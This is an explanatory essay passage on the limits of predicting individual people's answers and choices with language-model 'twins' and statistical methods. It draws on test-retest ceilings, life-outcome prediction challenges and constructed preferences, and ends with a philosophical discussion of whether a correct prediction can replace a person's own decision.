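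Nobody can ask Maria the same question a hundred times, but researchers can separate the stable part of people's answers from the noise by asking enough people twice. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that 2,057 people in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They counted what the two answers shared as stable and what changed between them as noise. They then estimated how much each part contributes to the variation around each question's average answer, and how much of each stable part a predictor could recover.

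| Part of the deviation from the item mean | Share of the variation | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Question-specific | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2 per cent. That is the test–retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain, assuming the noise is unrelated to the prediction. The twins explained 5.28 per cent, or about 9 per cent of that ceiling. Expressed as correlations (by taking square roots), the ceiling is about 0.78 and the twins scored 0.23.

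People do change their answers, but this explains only some of what the twins missed. Most of it was stable. The participants' own earlier answers, which the twins never received, recovered more than half of the question-specific part. They did not recover all of it because earlier answers also contain noise, as Maria's 60 did.

The participants in the Columbia studies answered only once, so nobody can measure the ceiling directly. Ahn and colleagues assumed that the same 61.2 per cent was stable and estimated that those twins recovered 9 per cent of the question-specific part, about the same share as on Twin-2K-500.

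### Missing information or unused information

Maria's 500 answers to other questions may not contain enough information to predict her view on this one, or the model may fail to use the information they do contain. There is evidence for both explanations.

Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method that gives each earlier answer a weight. It learned the weights from some participants and then predicted the answers of others. It explained 15.35 per cent of the variation on Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 per cent for the language model, and 9 per cent on the Columbia studies, compared with 4.44 per cent. The regression had an unfair advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the target question. But it could use only what was in the records, so they must contain more information about people than the language model extracted.

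However, 15.35 per cent is only a quarter of the ceiling. The rest may depend on patterns too subtle for a set of weights to capture, but the information needed to predict much of it is probably missing from the records.

Further training on people's answers did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found that, for a typical question, the spread of its predictions was 93 per cent of the spread of people's answers, up from 63 per cent. But the question-specific part that it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variation to 1.7. The predictions differed more from person to person, but those differences matched the real people less well. Anyone who checked only whether the simulated answers were varied enough would have counted this as an improvement.

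Information that bears on the question does help. On ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about whether people supported particular policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points that were stable and specific to the question. On 29 questions outside that set, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The personas contained each person's party and ideology, which are good guides to whether someone supports a policy but not to most other things.

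In the Columbia studies, however, the correlations were lower than usual for political outcomes. They were also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and higher for personality, cognitive tasks and people's dealings with technology. The Columbia questions were often less direct than whether someone supports a policy. One example is what people think of somebody who donates to both parties. That could explain the difference, but neither team tested it.

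### Beating the most common answer

Park and colleagues' revised study gives the best evidence that a model can do much better than the average. They reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and removed 27 survey questions whose wording was too close to the interviewer's questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
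| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics barely improved the model's predictions, which fits the finding from Psych-201 that short personas hardly change them. The interview closed half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and how consistently the person gave the same answers. The interview and survey together closed two thirds of it. This is a counterexample to the idea that twins can only reproduce averages. With both sources, the model's answers matched the real person's more often than they matched those of a simulation with no personal information (73 per cent against 64). With demographics alone, they matched the simulation's more often.

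Ahn and colleagues could not have found this, since the interviews are not public and were not in their four datasets. The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on how closely the information relates to the question. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, and so did the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the explicit answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. The version that also had survey answers was given all of the person's other answers to the same survey.

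An experiment from the 2024 version supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o people's survey and game answers instead of the interview, but removed every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. On average this removed only 4 per cent of the answers. The model then reached 76 per cent of people's own consistency, about the same as guessing the most common answer. In the revision, where the model kept the answers from the same category, survey data alone did as well as the interviews, at roughly 87 per cent. The two versions also differ in their models and samples, so those answers may not account for the whole gap.

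The newer model seems to matter less. With interviews alone, GPT-4o reached 85 per cent of people's own consistency in 2024, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 87 per cent in 2026. The later test was a little harder because the researchers had removed some questions. Even so, the gain is small for a period when language models improved greatly at most other things.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and another owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but the revision came afterwards. Other researchers can apply for the participants' and simulations' survey answers, but not for the interviews, so they can check the scores but cannot rebuild the simulations.

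### A model trained to predict individuals

Park and colleagues mostly used general-purpose assistants. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, specifically to predict people's answers. They built it from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. In training, Chiron received part of a person's record and had to predict answers that the researchers had held back. The training used more than a million answers. At the same time, Chiron learned to estimate 109 psychological traits, such as conscientiousness and self-esteem, from the same records, because the researchers expected this to improve its predictions.

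Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 29 datasets. Twenty-three were questionnaires and attitude surveys, and the others came mostly from personal writing and social media. Chiron predicted the exact answer 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for the best of four other models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the original Qwen model), and it came first on 28 of the 29 datasets.

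Chiron's lead over strong models is large, but the main results do not compare it with predicting the most common answer to each question. This omission matters a great deal because Chiron had trained on 25 of the 29 collections. The people in the test were new to it, but it had seen many others answer the same questionnaires, so it could learn the usual answer to each question. The other models had only general knowledge to predict that answer from.

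We can estimate how much this helped from the other four collections, which Ye and colleagues kept out of the prediction training. Chiron still came first on all four, so some of what it learned carries over. But its average lead over the best rival was 2.1 percentage points (39.1 against 37.0), compared with 9.7 points on the collections it had trained on. The four were also not completely new to Chiron, because three appear among the questionnaires it used to learn to measure traits.

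Ahn and colleagues found a similar drop in another model, trained on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments. After they removed the item means, one version of the model explained 7.57 per cent of the variation in the experiments it had trained on, and 0.73 per cent in 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini without this training explained 1.77 per cent in the new experiments. Training on individuals can therefore improve predictions for new people, but so far it has improved them much less for new questions.

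### Choices with money at stake

Almost all of these results concern what people say on questionnaires, but Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, and in another, how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone.

The interviews did not improve predictions here. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 whatever personal information they had, while people's own repeated choices had an error of 0.21. People were therefore consistent enough for better predictions to be possible, but the model with two hours of Maria's conversation did no better than predicting the average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people understand themselves but not how they behave when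 generosity costs them money. The simulations also made choices closer to the highest-earning ones than people did, and richer information did not correct this.

Models that the researchers trained on the participants' choices did reach errors of 0.24 and 0.25, but by making the same prediction for nearly everyone. This can work because the median is the best single number for keeping this kind of error low, and the mean can be worse. If four people give 0, 50, 50 and 50 pounds, predicting the mean of 37.50 for everyone gives an average error of 18.75 pounds, while predicting the median of 50 gives 12.50. A model can therefore beat the mean on such a measure without containing any information about individuals.

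People's past choices may predict what they do with money better than what they say about themselves does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from their past choices, and another copy predicted them from the person's instructions. Any of these sets of choices could determine the participant's bonus, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

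The agent with the past choices predicted 74 per cent of the new choices correctly, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71 per cent. An agent with only two past choices was as accurate as the one with the instructions. The problem seems to be how people write instructions, because instructions that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the past choices. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

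The 74 per cent figure is hard to judge. The main comparison is between the two agents, and does not include a rule that predicts the majority's choice in every pair. Two of the 13 pairs were deliberately easy, with one lottery plainly better or worth much more on average, so nearly everybody should choose the same way. Many of the new pairs were also slight variations on the old ones, so the agent given the person's choices almost had their answers to the same questions. A person's own earlier answers were also the best predictor in Ahn and colleagues' analysis.

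The three-point gap is easier to interpret, since both agents predicted the same choices by the same people. But the gap might not come entirely from learning about each person, because a few real choices by anyone could correct a model that predicts people will be more rational than they are. Giving the agent somebody else's choices and measuring how far its score fell would separate the two effects.

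Individual results also differed widely from the average. Past choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people which agent should choose for them, people picked the more accurate one no more often than by chance.

### Who is harder to predict

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the hardest people to predict were those whose choices departed most from the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone chooses a certain 50 pounds over an 80 per cent chance of 70, but a 20 per cent chance of 70 pounds over a 25 per cent chance of 50. The second offer is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change her choice under the standard theory. Many people do switch, and those who often did so were harder to predict from their choices and harder still from their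 instructions.

The Columbia twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. Peng and colleagues link this to the models' training text, in which some groups appear much more than others. A simpler explanation could account for part of it. A twin whose predictions stay close to the average will do well for people near the average, whatever text it learned from.

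Better information narrowed most of these gaps in Park and colleagues' revised study. With demographics alone, accuracy on the General Social Survey differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups, and by 3.7 points between income groups. With interviews and survey answers, those gaps fell to 2.7 and 2.6 points, no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. The gap between political ideology groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2. Religious attendance was the exception, where the gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

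## How predictable a person's choices can be

Some of the errors that models make when they predict people would disappear with a better model. Others would remain, because the information the model has doesn't settle what the person will do. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express the difference as a formula. If $Y$ is what a person does, $X$ is what the predictor knows about her and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction, the average squared error has two parts:

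$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Suppose 100 people have exactly the same record, and 70 of them accept an offer. The best available prediction for each of them is 70 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A model that predicts 90 per cent for everyone scores 0.25. Better training could remove the extra 0.04, but to get below 0.21 the model needs new information that distinguishes some of these people from others.

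"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with the information at hand. How much more there is to learn depends on why people with the same record choose differently.

### The same choice, made twice

The simplest test of predictability is to give one person the same choice twice. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) had people answer the same 100 questions on two separate occasions, choosing between two gambles each time. They wanted to compare theories of choice under risk, but researchers can also use the repeated answers to count how often people chose differently the second time.

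People quite often choose differently when given the same choice again. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants repeated a choice between options they had found almost equally good, and 29 per cent of them switched. According to the study, reversal rates of up to a third are common in this literature. In a similar check in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, participants switched 24 per cent of the time when repeating choices about health.

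A reversal rate of 25 per cent limits even the best predictor to an accuracy of roughly somewhere between 75 and 85 per cent. Suppose that each time Maria faces a choice, she picks the option she favours with probability $p$, whatever she picked before. She then switches between two occasions with probability $2p(1-p)$. If she switches a quarter of the time, $p$ is about 0.85, so a predictor that knew which option she favoured would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But she would also switch a quarter of the time if she picked between two options at random, with equal odds, on half the questions and always gave the same answer on the rest. The best possible predictor would then be right only 75 per cent of the time.

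That limit applies to choices like the ones in the experiment, and researchers often deliberately repeat the hardest ones. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measured how the difficulty of choosing between a sooner and a later payment affects how often people reverse their choices. It measured difficulty by comparing how far apart the two options are in value with how dissimilar they are. People reversed their choices on about 5 per cent of the easiest problems and about four times that share of the hardest. The researchers assigned the problems at random, so the gap can't come from more erratic people getting the harder ones.

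*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) may have found a limit of this kind. It fitted two models to the choices that 142 people made between gambles, then used them to predict the same people's later choices. An established model predicted 73 per cent correctly, and a more elaborate one predicted 74 per cent. The paper suggests that the models reached a limit because people's choices are probabilistic. The similar scores are weak evidence of a limit, since both models could be missing the same thing. But 74 per cent is about the highest accuracy possible if people switched a quarter of the time, mostly between gambles they found almost equally attractive.

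Some of the switching has ordinary causes, which calling a choice probabilistic doesn't identify. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without telling them how any lottery had turned out. In the last round, 57.5 per cent of participants made choices that fit one consistent ranking, nearly twice the share in the first round. So practice alone removed some of the inconsistency. About a quarter of the participants were consistent across all 75 decisions, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two of the lotteries, so they could switch between those lotteries without contradicting themselves.

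But indifference can't explain every reversal. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning that if we treat every reversal as indifference, we will find indifference everywhere. The online appendix *Stochastic choice and preferences* reports that the closeness of two lotteries in value did not fully explain how often people switched on hard questions.

A better model could learn which choices are near ties and give them probabilities close to 50 per cent. It would then be well calibrated, but it still couldn't reliably predict which option Maria will choose. Often this matters little, because she doesn't much mind which one she gets. It matters more when two options are about equally appealing overall but very different, such as two jobs in different cities.

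### Events that no record contains

Laboratory experiments usually show everything relevant to a choice on the screen, but decisions in daily life also depend on illnesses, friendships and arguments at home that rarely get into a dataset. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes from one of the richest datasets in social science. The data came from a study that had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000.

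The organisers gave each team 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also learned six facts about life when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had suffered material hardship
- whether it had lost its home through eviction
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
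- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and the organisers kept some of the answers secret until the end. The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of predicting the average for everyone}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the 160 teams used a wide range of methods, and that their best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. Salganik and colleagues found that a simple regression did almost as well as the best entries. It used three facts about the mother at the child's birth and a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, at age nine.

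The results would have looked much better if they had been scored by the share of correct predictions. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so a model that predicted no evictions would have been correct about 94 per cent of the time.

The Challenge tested whether people's life outcomes are predictable, and those outcomes depend only partly on their own choices. For example, landlords decide on evictions and employers decide on layoffs. Of the outcomes tested, job training comes closest to being the person's own decision, and the best score for predicting it was only about 0.05.

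The teams' predictions were so similar that even the two most different were closer to each other than the best was to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same few families. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes that some people are intrinsically hard to predict and that changing the algorithm will not help. The second claim is well supported for this dataset. But every team had the same data, and any prediction near the average will miss a child with unusually good or bad grades, so the results don't show whether other information would have made those children predictable.

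Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far above or below what the best algorithm had predicted. One child, Bella, had a happy childhood with two employed parents. After the researchers had collected the last of the data used for prediction, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Another, Charles, usually did well at his online school, but in the one term that counted he was working in the basement, where he played video games. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75.

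No survey at age nine could have recorded either event, but better questions might have helped in other cases. Lola did better than predicted, partly because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school while her mother was in trouble. A survey could have asked about neighbours. Hennessey had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The interview revealed physical fights and nights when her mother threw her out. A finer scale might have distinguished her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

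Asking each family more questions lowers the irreducible error but can raise the learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. With 1,000 facts about each family, a model that considers every fact and every pair of facts must estimate 500,500 numbers from a few thousand families. Lundberg and colleagues also did not find a small set of extra questions that would have helped much.

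Most outcomes in the study, not only those six, were hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other, all of which tend to persist.

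Outcomes that combined several survey questions were easier to predict than single answers (a median of 0.06 versus 0.02). Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because chance influences on the separate answers partly cancel out. By the same reasoning, whether Maria usually turns down extra work should be easier to predict than whether she will turn it down this Friday.

### Language models and life histories

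Cantrell and colleagues did not test language models, which might do better. A model already trained on a great deal of text about families, schools and jobs doesn't have to learn everything from a few thousand cases, so its learning error might be smaller.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, used a long-running German survey to write out the lives of about 65,000 people as lists of dated events, such as finishing school, marrying or changing jobs. They then trained an open model from the French company Mistral on these lists. Given a person's life up to some point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for XGBoost, a standard statistical method not trained on language. The gap was much larger when the prediction also had to get the person's age right (35.3 per cent against 15.0), so most of the language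 model's advantage was in predicting timing.

These figures look far better than the Challenge's, but the task was easier. The model had to predict the next event in a sequence, while the teams in the Challenge had to predict outcomes several years ahead. Some events also almost always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start, and predicting them doesn't require understanding the person.

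Having a child is a better test, because people usually make that decision for themselves. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) reports on a competition to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. Competitors could use a survey and government records on the whole population, and they submitted more than 70 models. Accuracy was modest. Chance affects conception and whether a pregnancy lasts, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, but even the best models fell short of that limit. Sivak and Stulp doubt that a lack of data explains the result.

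Satish, Hafner and colleagues have since tried a language model on the same problem. For *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, they wrote summaries of the lives of 6 million Dutch people and trained an open model on them, which they named Cruijff. It predicted births more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark. Its accuracy improved further when they added a conventional statistical model's predictions to the summaries, so those predictions contained information from the records that Cruijff had not picked up. Language models can therefore reduce the learning error a little, but none of these studies suggests that they can make up for facts missing from the records.

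### Preferences made in the act of choosing

All of this assumes that Maria has a preference that the predictor must discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on that assumption in the 1970s. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* explains their finding with two bets, one with a 28 in 36 chance of winning 10 dollars and the other with a 3 in 36 chance of winning 100 dollars. The bets pay nearly the same on average, about 7.80 and 8.30 dollars. Most people take the safer bet when choosing between the two, but most put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each.

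The effect is large. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, participants chose between such bets twice and also bid for each one. They picked the safer bet both times in 66 per cent of the pairs, yet they bid more for the riskier bet in 61 per cent.

Slovic and others concluded that people construct many of their preferences when someone asks for them. If Maria recalled how much each bet was worth to her, she would favour the same bet whether she was choosing or setting prices. She doesn't, so at least one of her answers must come from a method that the question prompted. Because a price is a sum of money, she may start from the prize and not adjust it down far enough. When she chooses, she may give more weight to the chance of winning. A rival explanation is that people compare the bets when they choose but judge each one in isolation when they set a price. In *Easier comparison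 of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) made it easier to compare the bets while pricing them, and the reversals did not decline.

A constructed preference can still be predictable. The reversals follow a regular pattern, so a model can learn that people will choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Prediction is harder when the predictor doesn't know how somebody will put the question. On this view, "Which bet will Maria pick if we show her both?" has an answer, but "Which bet does Maria prefer?" may not have one until somebody asks her in a particular way, however much data the predictor has about her.

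Critics reply that many preferences are stable and that the experiments mostly show people being imprecise about them. *Ambiguity preferences for health* supports this reply. Its participants switched on 24 per cent of the repeated choices, but the researchers also twice used a series of choices to find the point at which each person was indifferent between two options. For choices with known risks, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.92. People wavered when they were close to indifferent, but their indifference points barely changed. The test–retest ceiling of 61.2 per cent on Twin-2K-500 also shows that most of what distinguishes people's survey answers lasts for weeks.

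Some inconsistencies may also be plain mistakes. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed participants which of their choices conflicted with standard principles of rational choice and let them choose again. They argue that the reconsidered choices are a better guide to what people prefer. A defender of Slovic could answer that people were constructing a preference the second time too, with a hint about what a good one looks like. For prediction, this dispute matters less than the fact that the two choices can differ, so a predictor has to specify which one it is predicting.

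Lichtenstein and Slovic's case is strongest for unfamiliar trade-offs, such as pricing a bet that nobody has offered before, and much weaker for someone who has refused meat for twenty years. People probably construct more of their behaviour in this way when more of it is new to them.

### What people write and what they do

Another problem for a model that learns about people from their writing is that they write about some choices far more than others. Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle. Of the 900 who keep it, 2 per cent post a review, and of the 100 who return it, 20 per cent do. That makes 18 reviews from people who kept the kettle and 20 from people who returned it. A model that learned only from these reviews would estimate that more than half of all buyers return the kettle, when only one in ten does. More reviews of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong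 figure.

People also describe their behaviour inaccurately, even when asked directly. For his classic study *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of open hostility to Chinese people. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than nine in ten of the 128 that replied said no. The comparison isn't perfect, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and turning away a polite couple accompanied by a white professor is harder than writing "no" on a form. Still, a model trained on the letters would have wrongly predicted a refusal for almost every visit.

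Most gaps between what people say and what they do are smaller than the one LaPiere found. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies that had measured what people intended to do and then what they did. Intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so they help predict behaviour but leave most of the variation unexplained. In experiments with gambles, people's choices usually follow the same general patterns whether the stakes are hypothetical or real, but they differ in degree. Similarly, the two-hour interviews in Park and colleagues' study improved predictions of survey answers but not of what people did with real money.

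What people say about themselves sometimes predicts their choices better than records of their behaviour. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that turned Dutch government records into the texts used to train Cruijff. It notes that such records probably omit illegal behaviour and don't capture people's own experience of their lives. In the Dutch fertility competition, predictions from the survey were slightly better than those from the records, although the survey covered far fewer people. Cantrell and colleagues attribute the survey's advantage largely to its questions about whether people intended to have children, which no government office had recorded.

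Writing can also reveal things the writer did not mean to report. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that models could use essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments could. The result may not carry over to pupils today.

Better training can probably do more about the gap between what people say and what they do than about any other source of error. Developers can train a model on recorded behaviour, as the Centaur team did with choices from experiments, but nobody records most private decisions.

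### Predictable and free

Even if some of a person's choices are almost perfectly predictable despite these limits, she may still make them freely.

Suppose someone offers your friend a bribe. You are certain she will refuse, and she does. She refused because of what she thinks of bribery, which is also how you knew she would. The refusal is her own settled judgement, and it is hard to see how your knowing about it could make it less her own. If she had been undecided, she would have been harder to predict, but that would not have made her any freer.

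Other choices are just as predictable and much less free. A man with a gun to his head will hand over his wallet, so something other than predictability must separate him from your friend. A person with an addiction plausibly differs from your friend in how their choices respond to reasons. Your friend would gladly take the same money as wages for honest work, whereas a severely addicted person might take the drug however good the reasons against it. A single accurate prediction can't distinguish these cases, so we would have to ask what each person would do if the circumstances changed.

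Incompatibilists hold that determinism excludes freedom. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists can accept that your prediction took nothing away from your friend, because their objection is to determinism. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the best-known version of their argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, your friend's refusal follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before she was born. Neither of those is up to her. What follows from things that are not up to her is not up to her either, so her refusal isn't up to her. This holds even though she acted on her own judgement, because the distant past and the laws would have fixed that judgement too.

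Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if determinism is true, usually answer that your friend could have taken the bribe in the sense that matters, which is that she would have taken it if she had judged it right to. Incompatibilists reply that, if determinism is true, she could not have judged it right. The two sides disagree about what it takes for someone to be able to do otherwise, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't settle that.

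Some incompatibilists who believe that people are free, such as Robert Kane, argue that a person's character can come partly from earlier choices that nothing determined. Your friend may once have been torn about whether to be honest, and her choices then made her someone who now refuses bribes without hesitation. On this view, her refusal today can be both predictable and free, because she helped to form the character that leads her to refuse.

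Very accurate predictions are only weak evidence for determinism, and failed ones are only weak evidence against it. Physicists can predict very precisely what share of a large sample of radioactive atoms will decay in an hour, although on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics nothing determines which atoms will. Similarly, a model could be perfectly calibrated about a thousand people whose individual choices were undetermined. Every predictor can also fail to foresee a fully determined event. Nobody foresaw the death of Bella's father, but we can infer from this only that the researchers lacked the relevant facts, not whether earlier causes had already fixed it.

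## Why a correct prediction is not the person's own decision

Your friend's refusal of the bribe was predictable and still her own, because she was the one who refused. Now imagine a system that is certain Maria will turn down a job, and sends the refusal before she has seen the offer. It is right about what she would have done. There is a simple argument that she has nothing to complain about:

1. The system knows what Maria would choose.
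2. What matters is that she gets what she would choose.
3. So nothing is lost if the system chooses for her.

The evidence on individual prediction gives plenty of reason to doubt the first step. But an objection based only on errors would weaken as models improve, so we will assume that the system is always right about Maria. The argument then depends on the second step.

### Agreement that never took place

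If the system is right, Maria would have agreed to the refusal it sent. Consent that a person would give if asked, but hasn't given, is called hypothetical consent. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" and doesn't bind people as an actual one does. He was criticising John Rawls, who based his theory of justice on the principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin granted that everyone would agree to Rawls's principles under those conditions, but asked why that should bind real people who never agreed to them.

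One of Dworkin's examples is a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would have agreed to a rule requiring them to throw it in if somebody had suggested one before the game, but Dworkin thinks this gives him no further reason to do so. If throwing the hand in is fair, he should do it for that reason. If he can show that it isn't fair, a real agreement made before the game would still count against him, but he never made one.

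The prediction that Maria would refuse is good evidence that refusing suits her. But she hasn't refused, and she has done nothing that gives the system the right to refuse for her.

Another of Dworkin's examples is less useful here. A man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for 100 dollars on Monday. He learns its value on Tuesday, and no court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. The example shows that a hypothetical agreement can go out of date, but our system predicts what Maria would choose today, given what she knows now.

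Dworkin treats that kind of case differently. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, Dworkin thinks this helps justify giving him one, even if the man later condemns the doctor for it. In Dworkin's view, the man has "lost nothing" by not being consulted, because he would have consented.

That comes very close to the conclusion of the three-step argument. But suppose the same man is awake, and a doctor who is certain he would accept starts the transfusion without asking. Her prediction is as good as before, yet he now has serious grounds for complaint. So the prediction can't have been the whole justification in the first case, and it also mattered that he couldn't answer.

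A defender of the argument will want to know what the conscious man has lost, since he gets the same blood either way.

### What people get from choosing

In *The Significance of Choice*, two lectures from 1986, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes several reasons why people want what happens to them to depend on their own choices.

The most obvious reason to value choice is that choosing tends to get people what they want. Scanlon likes to order his own food in restaurants because he usually knows what he will enjoy. He calls this the instrumental value of choice and points out that it depends on the circumstances. Choosing is less useful to him if he is drunk or trying to impress his companions, and in an exotic restaurant he might get a better meal if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him.

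A perfect predictor of Maria's choices is no better than Maria at picking food she will enjoy. If she would order a very hot curry to show off, the system orders it for her, and she regrets it just as much. Anybody who cares only about her enjoyment should want a system that predicts what she will like rather than what she will choose. But the system that predicts her choices does no worse than Maria either, so the three-step argument would succeed if choosing had only instrumental value.

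Scanlon thinks choices can also express the person who makes them, which he calls their demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she likes if she picked it. The present means more if it reflects his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. For similar reasons, he wants to choose his own pictures and furniture, even if a decorator would do it better, and he feels this more strongly about his career and how he lives.

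His last reason is that being denied a choice can be demeaning. When adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them suggests that she isn't competent to make it. A woman whose father answers the waiter for her has reason to be annoyed even if he orders what she wanted. Scanlon says such choices have symbolic value, which is lost even when someone else correctly predicts what the person would choose. *The concise argument*, a journal editorial, describes how Tom Walker applies the idea to healthcare. On this view, a patient who trusts her doctor may be happy to let the doctor choose between two antibiotics but still want to be offered the choice.

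The conscious patient has lost something of this last kind. The doctor treated the patient's answer as unnecessary, even though the decision was about the patient's own body and he could make it himself.

### A gift and a grocery order

Scanlon's example of the anniversary present becomes harder if we add the system. Left to himself, a husband would spend two evenings thinking and then buy an old edition of the novel his wife was reading when they met. The system predicts this, buys the same copy and has it wrapped, so he never thinks about what to give her.

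The gift keeps much of its meaning, because the system predicted what he would choose and the book still fits what he knows about his wife. But he didn't spend the two evenings on it, and a present is partly a sign that somebody was willing to. His wife would have good reason to value it less if she found out, and if he doesn't tell her, he lets her believe falsely that he chose it himself.

A defender could reply that we have described the husband's choice too narrowly. If he would choose to pick the present himself, then getting what he would choose includes picking it himself. That may be true, but the system can't give him this by picking the present for him. Even if it picks the same book, he loses something that matters, whether or not we count picking it himself as part of "what he would choose."

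Maria's weekly grocery order is different because she buys the same milk, eggs and coffee every time, and nobody learns anything about her from the fact that she clicked on them herself. If a system can fill the basket exactly as she would, she will probably be glad to be rid of the job. Many everyday choices are like this, and it would be odd to protect people from losing choices they never wanted to make.

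Scanlon can accept this, because he never claims that every choice has all these kinds of value. He considers the freedom to ride in a car without a seat belt trivial, but notes that other people think losing it is a real loss. The same kind of choice can also differ in value from one situation to another. Shopping for dinner may be much more like choosing the anniversary present when the dinner is for a friend whose mother has just died.

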